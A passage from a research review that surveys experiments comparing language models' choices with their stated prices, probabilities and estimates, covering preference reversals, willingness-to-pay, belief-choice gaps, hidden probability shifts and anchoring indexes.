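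The switch point had been 7.57 for GPT-4.1 and 9.29 for GPT-5.1. Mikaelson and colleagues attribute the trend to newer models calculating the mean payoff and choosing accordingly. That calculation gives the same answer however the question is worded, and rewording barely moved the switch points of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6. The exception was Claude Opus 5, whose switch point moved by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether the sure amounts appeared together or in separate prompts. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik likewise found that reasoning models came closer to maximizing the mean payoff than conversational models did.

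Neither study asked for prices, so they can't show whether reversals have disappeared. But a model that computes the mean payoff both when choosing and when pricing should give consistent answers unless the gambles have the same mean. The results for GPT-5.5 and the other three models may therefore overstate the problem in newer models.

If the reversals are real, they could have several causes. One is scale compatibility, the idea that a question about dollars draws attention to the dollar prize. Another is that a model has several coherent ways of answering and the prompt affects which one it uses. It might compute mean payoffs in some calls and look for the likelier win in others. The models may also have learned the pattern from descriptions of the human experiments in their training data. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but gambles that look nothing like the textbook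 examples would help test the training-data explanation.

The results also come from separate calls, so they don't show whether a model would contradict itself within one conversation. The work was done by one researcher, who presented it as unfinished and asked readers to criticize the method.

### Voting for a tax and naming the most it is worth

A second comparison between choices and numbers comes from Alexander and Kling (2026). In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, they adapted a survey that economists had used to find out how much American households would pay for cleaner rivers and lakes. They told each model that it was advising a family of four and asked for a yes or no vote on a water-quality policy that would raise the family's taxes for five years. The added tax ranged from $20 to $3,000 a year.

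Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 of its first-round calls for a family earning $75,000, even when the tax was $3,000 a year. In an earlier round, when the researchers asked for the highest tax the family should accept, Haiku's median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650, although that family earned more, at $100,000. GPT-4o mini voted yes to the $3,000 tax 87% of the time but gave maximums of $400 to $1,200.

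This contradiction is larger than a reversal between two similar gambles, because Haiku recommended paying at least $1,350 a year more than the highest of its median maximums. Random variation between calls is very unlikely to explain it, because every vote was the same. The difference in income makes the conflict harder to explain, since the richer family should be willing to pay at least as much.

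The votes may be a poor measure of how much the model valued clean water, because a model inclined to say yes to any worthwhile-sounding policy would vote this way at any price. Alexander and Kling always listed "No" before "Yes", so they also could not rule out an effect of the order. The written maximums were unstable too, since letting Haiku reason before it gave a figure multiplied its answers by 2.8.

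The newest models in the study, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, responded sensibly to price. At $3,000, Sonnet 5 never voted yes and Terra voted yes 8% of the time. The researchers did not ask either model for a maximum price, so it is unclear whether the models' votes would be consistent with the maximums they gave.

### When two prices disagree

Two numerical answers can also be inconsistent with each other. The audit by Ford and colleagues, discussed earlier, found this with two dollar figures: the most a person would pay for a single flight, apartment or hotel room, and the price change that would make two offers equally attractive.

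Suppose flight A costs $220 and flight B costs $360, and the model estimates that the person would pay up to $300 for A and $400 for B. Buying A would leave the person $80 better off and buying B $40 better off, so B would have to be $40 cheaper to match A. The model can also be asked directly how much B's price would have to change to match A. If its answer is that B would have to be $10 cheaper, the two methods give A advantages of different sizes but both rank it higher. If its answer is that B could cost $15 more, the two methods rank the flights differently.

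Over 4,500 calls per model, the mismatch rates ran from 42% for Qwen 3.6 27B to 88% for Llama 3.3 70B, but reversals were much rarer. Ford and colleagues counted a reversal only when the methods clearly favored different offers after they allowed for noise. They found reversals in 2.1% to 12.5% of each model's 48 comparisons. GPT-5.5 gave mismatched figures in 40 comparisons but reversed its preference in only one.

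These results don't show that GPT-5.5 is more consistent about flights and apartments than about gambles, because the score in the gamble experiment includes noise and ties, while Ford and colleagues' count excludes both. The gamble experiment also used pairs of similar value, in which one gamble offered the better chance of winning and the other the larger prize, and close comparisons are the easiest to reverse.

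The mismatch rates also depend on how much a model's answers vary from call to call. On flights, even the single set of dollar values that best fit each model's answers had an error of about 5% of the listed prices for both Qwen and Llama. Yet 15 of Llama's 18 flight comparisons counted as mismatches and only 5 of Qwen's did, probably because Qwen's answers varied more, which makes a difference of the same size harder to distinguish from noise. A low mismatch rate can therefore result from noisy answers as well as consistent ones.

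Models gave conflicting answers even when the researchers asked the same question about each pair of offers. The researchers compared a model's direct answer about offers A and B with the sum of its answers along a path between them, such as from A to an intermediate offer and then to B. The two figures should match, just as the heights of two flights of stairs add up to the total climb. They differed detectably in 6.2% to 68.8% of comparisons, depending on the model. In a smaller test, all six models had larger average errors when the researchers split the path into eight or sixteen steps than when they used two.

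The wording of a price question also mattered in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which asked models for the minimum price at which they would sell an everyday product and the maximum they would pay for it. People usually ask more to sell something they own than they would pay to get it, a pattern called the endowment effect. All of the models tested, including versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3, did the opposite and set lower selling prices than buying prices. The gamble experiment asked only for selling prices, so asking for buying prices might have produced a different number of reversals.

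These results weaken the idea that the only inconsistency to explain is between choices and numbers. If two requests for dollar amounts can disagree this often, a disagreement between a choice and a price may depend on which price question was asked as much as on the difference between choosing and estimating.

### Inferring a price from choices

Researchers can also estimate what an option is worth to a model without asking it for a price. They give the model many choices between options that vary in price and other features, then estimate how much each feature affects its choices. They usually assume the choice rule described earlier, in which the model is more likely to pick an option with higher utility, and they calculate utility by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. The willingness to pay for a feature is its weight divided by the size of the weight on price.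 If a harbor view adds 0.6 to a room's utility and each extra $100 subtracts 0.4, the view is worth $150.

Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, used this method with 240 pairs of rooms at a Hong Kong hotel. Gemini 3.1 Pro's choices implied that access to the hotel's club was worth HK$849 a night, and Llama 3.3 70B's implied HK$1,874, compared with HK$437 in an earlier study of human guests. But the prompt described the club in more detail than the other features. When the researchers removed the words about breakfast and evening cocktails, Llama's figure fell to HK$864.

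The inferred prices can also become meaningless. When Reusens and colleagues told Gemini that the guest was on a business trip and the company would pay for everything, its choices implied that club access was worth HK$92,562, in a hotel whose most expensive room cost HK$3,200. Room price hardly mattered to a guest who wasn't paying, so its weight in the choices was close to zero, and dividing by that weight gives an enormous result. When the researchers described the guest as a student on a tight budget, Gemini chose the cheaper room every time, so they could not estimate what it would pay for anything else.

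*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) ran a similar test on 28 models, using real hotels in New York City. Five of the models picked the first option 88% to 100% of the time, whatever it was, so their preferences could not be inferred from their choices. Among the models that did respond to the hotels' features, the implied value of one extra point on a ten-point guest review score ranged from $68 to $1,071 for a room costing about $250.

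Changing the question's format changed these amounts considerably. Phi-4 Mini's figure fell from $1,020 to $147 when the model reasoned in writing before choosing. Gemma 2 9B's rose from $70 to $215 when the prompt included a brief description of the client. The models' ranking was more stable. Across the formats Kireyev tried on six of them, the models that valued reviews most in one format tended to do so in the others, with a rank correlation of at least 0.60.

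The values inferred from a model's choices can be close to human ones. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans chose between pairs of life stories that differed in income, lifespan and working conditions. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did, and the values it implicitly placed on several features were similar to the human ones.

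None of these studies also asked the models to state prices directly, so they don't measure the gap between stated prices and prices inferred from choices. In people, most of the classic preference reversals disappeared when values were inferred from repeated choices, which makes inferred values look more trustworthy than stated prices. But a model's inferred price can change severalfold with the wording of the choice, so a stated price that disagrees with it isn't necessarily wrong.

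### How consistent are choices with one another?

Models can look very consistent when researchers compare their choices only with their other choices. *Utility Engineering* (2025) popularized a method in which a model must choose between two states of the world by answering only "A" or "B". The researchers ask about many pairs, in both orders, and fit a utility to each state, so that the larger the difference between two utilities, the more likely the model is to choose the state with the higher one.

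Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, applied this method to seven models. The outcomes were policies and numbers of lives saved among people of particular religions or nationalities, or animals of particular species. The researchers fitted the utilities to some of the choices and used them to predict choices they had set aside. The predictions were 94.4% accurate on average, and no model scored below 88.9% in any category.

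A ranking can predict most of a model's choices even if the model's preferences between similar options often reverse. Suppose a model ranks 1,000 outcomes and follows its ranking, except that it picks at random when two outcomes are within 50 places of each other. Only about 10% of randomly drawn pairs are that close, so the ranking still predicts about 95% of the choices. Lichtenstein and Slovic's gambles would be among the close pairs. High overall accuracy shows that a model distinguishes good outcomes from much worse ones, but it gives little information about the comparisons in which a change of format is most likely to matter.

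Models appear less coherent in tests that concentrate on difficult comparisons. *Incoherent Values?* uses small improvements to search for cycles. A model might prefer an improved option A+ to A, prefer A to B, and yet prefer B to A+, which no ranking allows. The paper reports enough incoherence to conclude that models still fall short of fully coherent values. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) used trade-offs specific to AI systems. Only 8.3% of its 48 combinations of model and category showed meaningful coherence, and 54.2% showed no detectable preferences.

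Consistent choices may also tell us little about what a model does outside the choice task. Zhou and Ackerman asked models to write essays, translations and other texts, promising that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won a competition. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the text written for the higher-utility outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. When the models were instead urged to do well, judges preferred the resulting text 76.8% of the time, so the models could improve their work and the judges could tell.

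Gambles have a similar limitation. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Fish, Sosa and Murthy, 2026) compared 54 models on lotteries, surveys about attitudes to risk, and advice on people's real dilemmas, such as whether to start a new career. A model's numerical ratings on the surveys predicted how risky its advice was, but its choices between lotteries and sure payments did not. Among human participants, too, survey answers predicted which advice people preferred, but lottery choices did not. This suggests that even a genuine reversal between two gambles is weak evidence about how a model would handle a question on careers or health.

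### What a forced choice hides

A model that must answer "A" or "B" cannot indicate that the options are equally good. If researchers present the options in both orders and the model picks each one half the time, it could be indifferent, or it could always be picking whichever option comes first. The method in *Utility Engineering* combines the answers from both orders, so both cases produce an even split.

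In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare pairs of values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and let them reply "Equal Preference" or "Depends" instead of picking one. Depending on the model, 48.2% to 100% of replies were neutral, where a forced choice would have recorded a preference.

Mahajan and colleagues then compared each model's ranking of the values with the ranking implied by its choices in concrete dilemmas. When the models had to choose in both tasks, the correlation between the two rankings was about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could give neutral replies about the abstract values, because the researchers left those replies out of the ranking. When models could also give neutral replies in the dilemmas, the correlations for many of them fell to around zero or below, because too few definite choices remained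 for a reliable ranking.

A model may give a neutral reply for reasons other than indifference. Asked whether truthfulness matters more than privacy, it may reasonably answer "depends" because the question lacks context. Offering a neutral option may also lead models to avoid difficult comparisons. The high rates of neutrality therefore show that many forced choices don't reflect a firm preference, but they don't show that the model is indifferent between the options.

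With gambles, a more direct check is to raise the D-bet's prize by a dollar or two. If a model priced both gambles at $8 and chose the P-bet only to break the tie, it should now choose the D-bet. If it prices the D-bet clearly higher after the increase and still chooses the P-bet, a tie can no longer explain the conflict between its prices and its choice.

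## Experiments that compare a model's choice with its stated probability

A model's stated probabilities are easier to check than the prices it puts on gambles. A gamble has no correct price, so when a model's choice conflicts with its price, it is often hard to tell which one is wrong. But if a researcher controls how an event is generated, Bayes' rule gives the correct probability, and the payoffs then determine which option is better on average. The researcher can compare the model's stated probability with the correct one and check whether the model's choice follows from the probability it stated. A model has a belief-choice gap if it picks one option when its stated probabilities imply that another is better on average.

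### An irrelevant picture before an investment

In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) had eight of OpenAI's GPT models choose between a bond and a stock. The bond always paid $3, while the stock either paid $10 or lost $10. The stock was equally likely to be good or bad at the start. A good stock paid $10 with probability 75%, and a bad one with probability 25%. Each model played 100 blocks of six rounds. The stock stayed good or bad for a whole block, so the model could learn about it from the payoffs.

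Each round began with a picture, such as a celebrating athlete or a crime scene. The model described the memories the picture brought to mind and then chose the stock or the bond. Zheng revealed the stock's payoff, whichever asset the model had chosen, and asked for the probability that the stock was good. Zheng told the model in the instructions that the pictures were unrelated to the investment.

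Let *p* be the probability that the stock is good. The stock then pays $10 with probability 0.75*p* + 0.25(1 − *p*), or 0.25 + 0.5*p*, so its expected payoff is

10(0.25 + 0.5*p*) − 10(0.75 − 0.5*p*) = 10*p* − 5.

The stock's average payoff is more than the bond's $3 only if *p* is above 0.8. By Bayes' rule, after *k* good payoffs in *n* rounds, the correct value of *p* is 1/(1 + 3ⁿ⁻²ᵏ). One good payoff in one round gives 0.75 and an average payoff of $2.50, less than the bond's. Two good payoffs in two rounds give 0.9 and an average payoff of $4. The stock is therefore the better buy only when good payoffs outnumber bad ones by at least two.

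The models' stated probabilities were close to correct, averaging 49% when the true average was 50%, but their choices depended on the pictures. Zheng used ratings from human volunteers to sort the pictures into ten groups, from most negative to most positive. The models chose the stock less than 40% of the time after the most negative pictures and about 52% of the time after the most positive.

Each step up the ten groups raised the share of stock choices by 1.68 percentage points, after adjustment for the model's last stated probability, its earnings and other factors. Zheng multiplies this by ten to get an effect of 16.8 points, but the first and last groups are only nine steps apart, so the adjusted difference between them is closer to 15. The same step changed the stated probability by only 0.03 to 0.04 points.

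The models also chose the stock more often than their probabilities justified, even when Zheng removed the pictures. A model that puts the probability of a good stock at 0.75 may buy it because it is probably good, without calculating that it is worth only $2.50. A preference for risk could also lead a model to buy below the 0.8 cutoff, which assumes that only the average payoff matters. But neither explanation accounts for the effect of the pictures, which Zheng selected at random.

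The experiment also helps show whether a model would contradict itself within a single conversation, which the gamble experiments left open. Zheng ran each block as one conversation, so the models could see the probabilities they had given in earlier rounds. The gap persisted, even when Zheng told the models to base the choice only on their stated probability.

### Asking for the probability right after the picture

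In the main experiment, the models chose soon after seeing the picture but gave their probabilities only after seeing another payoff. This delay may partly explain why the picture affected the probabilities less than the choices. The instructions also said that a correct probability existed and promised a bonus for coming close to it, which gave the models a reason to calculate.

Zheng tested the effect of timing by asking for the probability right after the picture and for the choice afterward. Each step up the ten groups now raised the stated probability by 0.38 points, about ten times as much as before. Over ten steps, the increase is 3.8 points, less than a quarter of the effect on choices in the main experiment. The pictures therefore affected the models' estimates, but less than their choices.

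A shift of that size would rarely justify a different choice. After one good payoff, for example, it would raise the probability from 0.75 to about 0.79, still below the cutoff. When the order was reversed, the models' choices still responded to the pictures much more than their stated probabilities justified.

Zheng proposes that a picture prompts the model to recall cheerful or gloomy events, and that these recollections influence its choice. Among models shown the same positive picture, those that wrote a more positive recollection were more likely to choose the stock. For negative pictures, the relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance. The evidence is only correlational, because Zheng did not assign the recollections. Giving models recollections written by someone else would test the explanation more directly.

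### Newer models and models with extra training

The pictures had much less effect on the newer models. Each step up the ten groups raised stock choices by 2.44 points for the five models from the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, but by 0.31 points for GPT-5.4 and its two smaller versions. The newer models also lost less money by departing from their stated probabilities.

Zheng also had the models rate, on a scale from 1 to 10, their confidence in each probability. When confidence was in the lowest quarter, each step raised stock choices by about 3 points, compared with 1.1 points otherwise. An irrelevant picture seems to have the most influence when the model has little else to base its choice on.

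In another experiment, Zheng fine-tuned (further trained) one copy of GPT-4o mini on invented good news about companies and another on invented bad news. The first chose the stock 59% of the time and the second 34%. Zheng also fine-tuned two copies on invented restaurant reviews. The copy trained on positive reviews chose the stock 51% of the time and the copy trained on negative reviews 42%, even though restaurant reviews have nothing to do with stocks.

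These results show that irrelevant text can change how much risk a model takes. They are weaker evidence of a gap between a model's stated probabilities and its choices, because training on restaurant reviews also changed the probabilities. In the copy trained on positive reviews, the probabilities rose along with the stock choices, which made the gap smaller.

### Estimating payoffs before choosing

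If choices are more easily biased than estimates, asking for an estimate first might improve the choice. An older paper, *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024), found a large improvement of this kind. Models played eight slot machines in four fixed pairs, with average payoffs of $15 and $18 in the first pair, $21 and $24 in the second, and so on up to $33 and $36. Each model played each pair five times, and every prompt listed all the earlier payoffs from both machines.

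The researchers then offered new pairings, such as the $18 machine, which had been the better of its original pair, against the $21 machine, which had been the worse of its pair. A model that judged each machine by comparison with the other in its original pair would choose the $18 machine and earn $3 less on average. People often make this mistake, which psychologists call a relative-value bias.

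In the three pairings of this kind where the better machine paid $3 more, GPT-4 Turbo chose it only 13% to 17% of the time. When the researchers told the model to estimate how many dollars it would expect to win from each machine before choosing, it chose the better one 80% to 100% of the time. Llama 2 70B rose from about chance level to between 80% and 93%.

When Hayes and colleagues instead asked the models to rate their feelings about each machine from 1 to 7, GPT-4 Turbo still chose the better machine only 20% to 30% of the time. The models gave higher ratings to machines that had beaten the ones they were previously paired with. Dollar estimates helped, unlike these ratings, because they put the two machines on the scale that mattered for the choice.

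This may also explain why stating a probability first did not close the gap in Zheng's experiment. A model that has written that one machine pays $21 and the other $18 only has to compare the two amounts, but a model that has written a probability of 0.75 must still convert it into an expected payoff of $2.50 and compare that with $3. Zheng could have tested this by asking the model for the stock's expected payoff in dollars.

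A follow-up by Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, tested four models on five tasks. The bias appeared in two of the tasks when the record of past payoffs was neutral, and in four when each line of the record also compared the machines' payoffs. The comparisons raised accuracy on the original pairings from 74.6% to 81.5% but lowered it on new pairings from 77.1% to 73.4%. The follow-up did not include the instruction to estimate payoffs first, so the evidence for that remedy comes from only two models, both released in 2023.

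### How well stated probabilities predict choices

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found that the most capable models' stated probabilities are closely connected to their decisions, even though a belief-choice gap could suggest otherwise. They used 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, working out who is the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked 16 questions, some about probabilities and others about decisions.

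Some of the decisions should have had the same cutoff. Suppose a bet at 2:1 odds wins $2 if a patient has the disease and loses $1 otherwise. If *p* is the probability of disease, the bet is worth taking when 2*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above one third. A doctor who considers a missed case twice as bad as an unnecessary test should also order the test when *p* is above one third. A model that puts the probability at 60% but refuses the bet has a belief-choice gap, because by its own estimate the bet would earn 80 cents on average.

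Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single hidden number *z* between zero and one lay behind all 16 answers to a case. For a yes-or-no decision *j*, the model's probability of saying yes was

log[P(yes)/P(no)] = *a*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ log[*z*/(1 − *z*)].

The researchers estimated *z* from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. The predictions correctly ordered 80% to 95% of pairs of cases for highly capable models, but were much less accurate for weaker ones. The most capable models also gave conflicting answers to equivalent versions of a decision much less often.

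But a good fit does not rule out a belief-choice gap. *a*ⱼ and *b*ⱼ can differ between decisions, so each decision can have its own cutoff. A model that took the bet whenever *p* was above 50%, instead of one third, would still be easy to predict. In a stricter test, Smolin and Wilder used the cutoffs that the instructions implied, and the predictions for the strongest models remained accurate. But this test still allowed all the cutoffs to be too high or too low by the same amount.

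Smolin and Wilder's results are compatible with Zheng's. Zheng's models were also much more likely to choose the stock when they had stated a high probability that it was good, and the pictures had a smaller additional effect. Smolin and Wilder did not include irrelevant pictures, and a 3-point effect like the one in GPT-5.4 would hardly reduce the accuracy of their predictions.

The connection between a model's choices and its stated beliefs can be much weaker in less capable models. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) used games with hidden information, such as an opponent's cards, and compared each model's move with the best response to the model's own stated beliefs. Where the moves depended on the state of the game at all, agreement was 0.19 above chance for a Qwen model, 0.17 above chance for a Mistral model, and 0.04 below chance for an OLMo model. Some of the disagreement may be legitimate,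 because the question about beliefs assumed an opponent who could not be exploited, while the question about the move did not mention such an opponent.

Reasoning may bring a model's actions closer to its beliefs. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b move through a small maze. They inferred its beliefs about where it was from its internal activity, rather than by asking it, and inferred how much it valued each position from its moves. They measured how much value each move lost compared with the best move under those beliefs. The average loss was 0.467 when they forced the model to move immediately and 0.268 when it reasoned first.

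This measure is less direct than Zheng's comparison, because errors in the inferred values also count as a gap. Even after the model reasoned, those values predicted only 45% of its moves in new situations, with four moves to choose from. The clearest evidence is three examples in which the model moved toward a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly reported that the wall blocked the way.

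### When the probability moves and the choice does not

A bias can also affect a model's probabilities and leave its choices almost unchanged. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) reports this in Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe. Jev returns choices, scores and probabilities for other software to use, and does not write text. The researchers collected 41,500 responses from it in the autumn of 2026.

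When Jev chooses from a list, it returns a probability for every option and picks the option with the highest, so its pick cannot conflict with its probabilities. Those probabilities are for the answers themselves, such as "invest" or "do not invest", whereas the models in Zheng's experiment wrote down the chance that a stock was good.

One test used a classic problem in which people choose between a certain outcome and a risky one with the same average result. The researchers described the outcomes either as gains, such as lives saved, or as losses, such as lives lost. In the original human study, the share who chose the certain option fell from 72% with gains to 22% with losses. Jev chose it in all 500 responses with gains and in 485 of 500 with losses.

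Jev's picks showed almost no framing bias, but describing the outcomes as losses raised the probability it gave the risky option by an average of 34.3 percentage points. Its confidence scores indicate where this shift began and ended. With two options, confidence is the difference between their probabilities. It averaged about 90% with gains, which puts the risky option at about 5%, and between 16% and 25% with losses, which puts it at about 40%. Even with losses, the risky option was usually still the less probable of the two.

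The direction of the effect also depended on the scenario. Describing the outcomes as losses raised the probability of the risky option in the original problem, as it does in people, but lowered it by 10.7 points in an edited version, where Jev chose the certain option all 1,000 times.

The researchers also tested the sunk-cost fallacy, the tendency to continue with a bad project because of money already spent. In all 2,000 responses, Jev chose not to invest. But mentioning past spending raised its stated probability of investing from 1% to between 6% and 7% in the original scenario, and from zero to about 9% in an edited one.

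### How a threshold hides a shift

With two options, Jev picks whichever has a probability above 50%, so its pick changes only when a probability crosses 50%. As in the earlier diaper example, a large shift in probability can leave the pick the same, while a small one can reverse it.

The size of a change in picks is therefore a poor guide to the size of the change in probabilities, as another test shows. Imperatrice and colleagues offered Jev two equally costly programs, one that eliminated a risk and one that prevented more harm overall. Reversing the order of the programs changed the probabilities much less than the loss framing did, but changed the picks far more.

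| Change in the prompt | Option | Change in its average probability | Change in its share of picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses instead of gains, original problem | Risky outcome | +34.3 points | +3.0 points |
| Losses instead of gains, edited problem | Risky outcome | −10.7 points | 0 |
| Past spending, original problem | Investing | +5.5 points | 0 |
| Past spending, edited problem | Investing | +9.3 points | 0 |
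| Reversed order of the two programs | Program that eliminates one risk | +13.8 points | +34.0 points |

The average probability for the program that eliminated one risk rose from 33% to 47%, and about a third of individual responses were then above 50%. In the original framing problem, the probability of the risky outcome averaged about 40%, and only 15 of 500 responses were above 50%.

Sampling at temperature 1 reveals much of this hidden shift, because the share of picks then matches the returned probability, as Sun and Zhang proved. The risky outcome's rise from 5% to 40% would appear as 35 more risky choices in every 100 calls. But a model that always gives its most probable answer, as Jev does, hides the shift. Researchers who test such a model for bias by counting its picks may find none, even if the bias would change its picks between more closely matched options.

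The hidden shifts can matter because software often acts on probability thresholds. Imperatrice and colleagues give the example of a customer-service system that handles a request automatically if the model's probability is at least 80% and otherwise sends it to a person. A drop from 83% to 77% would send the request to a person, even though the model's preferred answer is the same. Similarly, suppose an investment firm reviewed every project for which Jev's probability of investing was above 5%. In the sunk-cost scenarios, the average project would qualify for review only if someone had already spent money on it.

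In Zheng's results, the pictures changed the choices but left the stated probabilities almost the same. A threshold on those probabilities cannot explain this. Something else must have influenced the choices, which may or may not have been the recollections that Zheng proposes.

### A familiar problem and its unfamiliar versions

Jev's picks were sometimes less stable. One problem asked whether a person was more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and also belong to an activist group. The first answer must be at least as probable as the second, because everyone who fits the second description also fits the first. Choosing the second is called the conjunction fallacy.

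Jev answered the original version correctly in all 500 responses and an edited version incorrectly in all 500. For the edited version, it assigned a probability of less than 3% to the correct answer, so a system that sent uncertain cases to a person would have missed all of these errors.

The original problem is famous, so the difference could be due to contamination, meaning that the problem or its answer was in Jev's training data. But all 1,500 of Jev's responses to three adapted versions of well-known trick questions were correct, so rewording a familiar problem doesn't always make Jev fail.

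Imperatrice and colleagues then wrote 30 more conjunction problems and collected 15,000 responses from Jev, 54% of which were wrong. Jev answered eleven of the problems correctly every time and nine incorrectly every time. Its accuracy was 52% when the single event came first in the list and 40% when the combination came first. In two problems, reversing the order changed the accuracy from 0% to 100%, so testing either problem in only one order would have shown a model that was always right or always wrong.

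### Scores without a threshold

Jev can also return a score, which it calculates as an average. If the levels of a scale are numbered *i* = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and *p*ᵢ is the returned probability of level *i*, the score is

*S* = Σᵢ *i* × *p*ᵢ.

Any shift of probability toward higher levels raises the score, even if the most probable level stays the same. A score can therefore show small biases that a pick would not.

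In one test, Jev recommended an opening price for a car buyer, and the researchers varied only the buyer's name. The average prices for six groups defined by ethnicity and gender differed by less than $11, on a scale from $28,750 to $30,895. When the prompt also stated the buyer's ethnicity and gender, the averages differed by about $20. Any bias in this scenario was very small.

An irrelevant number had a clearer effect. The researchers told Jev the total of two dice, then asked it to recommend a sentence of 3 to 9 months in a shoplifting case. Jev's average sentence was 6.25 months when the total was 3 and 6.55 months when it was 9. In the experiment on legal professionals that inspired the test, the averages for the same totals were 5.28 and 7.81 months. Each extra point on the dice added about 0.05 months to Jev's sentences and 0.42 months to the professionals'.

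Jev's sentences became slightly shorter as the dice total rose from 2 to 4, and generally longer only from 5 onward. Its average confidence never exceeded 17.6% at any total, which means that its probabilities were spread widely over the scale. TypeSafe warns against reading exact quantities from these scores. The dice clearly influenced Jev's answers, but the size of the effect in months is only approximate.

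## Experiments on anchoring in models' estimates

The dice total that slightly raised Jev's recommended sentences is an example of anchoring, in which a number seen beforehand pulls a later estimate toward it. Asking people to predict the margin of victory instead of picking a side seems to remove their bias toward favorites. But any number people have just seen can anchor their estimate, and in a football bet the number closest at hand is the point spread.

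### A choice followed by an estimate

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the classic experiment on anchoring in 1974. Participants watched a wheel stop at 10 or 65. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among participants who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

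The procedure is a choice task followed by an estimation task, and the bias is visible only in the estimates. Someone who thinks the answer is 25% and someone who thinks it is 45% will both say it is above 10% and below 65%, so their choices are the same even though their estimates differ by 20 points.

In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) gave language models the same task in three sentences, telling them that a roulette wheel had landed on 10, asking whether the percentage was larger or smaller than 10, and then asking for a best guess. A second prompt replaced 10 with 65.

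### The anchoring index

Karen Jacowitz and Daniel Kahneman introduced a measure in 1995 that makes such results comparable across questions:

anchoring index = (estimate after high anchor − estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor).

In the classic experiment, the index is (45 − 25)/(65 − 10) = 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect, and an index of 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors. A negative index means the estimates moved away from the anchors. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) puts the typical human range at 0.3 to 0.6.

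For quantities with no upper limit, such as distances or populations, Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, uses logarithms:

log index = [ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)].

Suppose a river is 300 km long and the anchors are 450 km and 200 km. A model that estimates 330 km after the high anchor and 270 km after the low one has a log index of ln(330/270)/ln(450/200) = 0.201/0.811 = 0.25. The ordinary index is almost the same, 60/250 = 0.24. But if the model had estimated 3,000 km after the high anchor, the ordinary index would be 10.9 and the log index 3.0. Using logarithms keeps one extreme answer from dominating an average over many questions.

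Neither version of the index separates anchoring from noise on a single question. A model that ignores the anchors but happens to answer 400 km in one call and 200 km in the other would have a log index of 0.85 or −0.85, depending on which call contained the high anchor. These errors cancel out over enough questions, but a model whose answers vary widely has to be tested on many questions.

### Shifts in the whole distribution

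Most anchoring studies record the number a model writes. Valencia-Clavijo instead recorded the probability that each of six small, older open models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2 7B, gave to each of the 101 answers from "0%" to "100%". He rescaled the probabilities to sum to one, used them to calculate the mean answer, as Jev does for its scores, and compared the means after the high and low anchors.

The classic question is famous enough that the models may have seen it in training, so he used it only as a check and based his results on five variations, such as the percentage of Asian or French-speaking countries. He first used the original anchors of 10 and 65, then other pairs that were also 55 points apart, such as 35 and 90.

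Higher anchors usually raised the mean estimate with both sets of anchors. The typical shift with the original pair was 7.2 points, an anchoring index of 0.13. The shift in the human experiment was 20 points, but that experiment asked a different question, and Valencia-Clavijo warns against comparing the two directly. Gemma 2B had some of the largest shifts, while Llama 2 7B's estimates sometimes fell when the anchor rose.

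The mean can shift because the whole distribution moves upward, or because the model occasionally repeats the anchor and is otherwise unaffected by it. A model that repeated the anchor 13% of the time would show a shift of 0.13 × 55 = 7.2 points, even if its most probable answer never changed. A researcher who recorded only that answer would find no anchoring, just as counting Jev's picks hid large changes in its probabilities.

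Valencia-Clavijo also measured how much the anchor contributed to the probability of each answer. He divided the prompt into the scene, the comparison, the question and the anchor. For each of the eight ways to include or omit the first three parts, he calculated how much adding the anchor changed each answer's log probability. He then averaged these changes over the eight cases and all the answers. In GPT-Neo 125M, this average was often smaller for the high anchor, even though the high anchor raised the estimates.

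The two results are compatible. If adding an anchor doubled the probability of every number from 0 to 100, its average contribution would be large, but the rescaled distribution would stay the same. The average contribution is therefore weak evidence that an anchor pulls estimates upward, and the shift in the mean is a better measure of anchoring.

### How the setup changes the conclusion

Vaccaro used anchoring to show how easily researchers can find whatever result they expect. She tested nine models from three families with every combination of three system prompt conditions, three distances between the anchors, and three ways of presenting the anchor. The system prompt (background instructions to the model) gave a human persona, offered an incentive, or was absent, and the anchor appeared in a comparison, embedded in the text, or as an incidental detail. She asked five questions and analyzed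 the answers with and without outliers. That makes 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 combinations, each with its own anchoring index.

The indexes ran from below zero to above 1. A researcher could choose among the combinations to report that models anchor like people, that they don't anchor, or that their estimates move away from the anchor. Testing several models would not prevent this. There are 84 ways to choose three models out of nine, and a researcher who tried them all could publish three that agreed and present the agreement as a sign of robustness.

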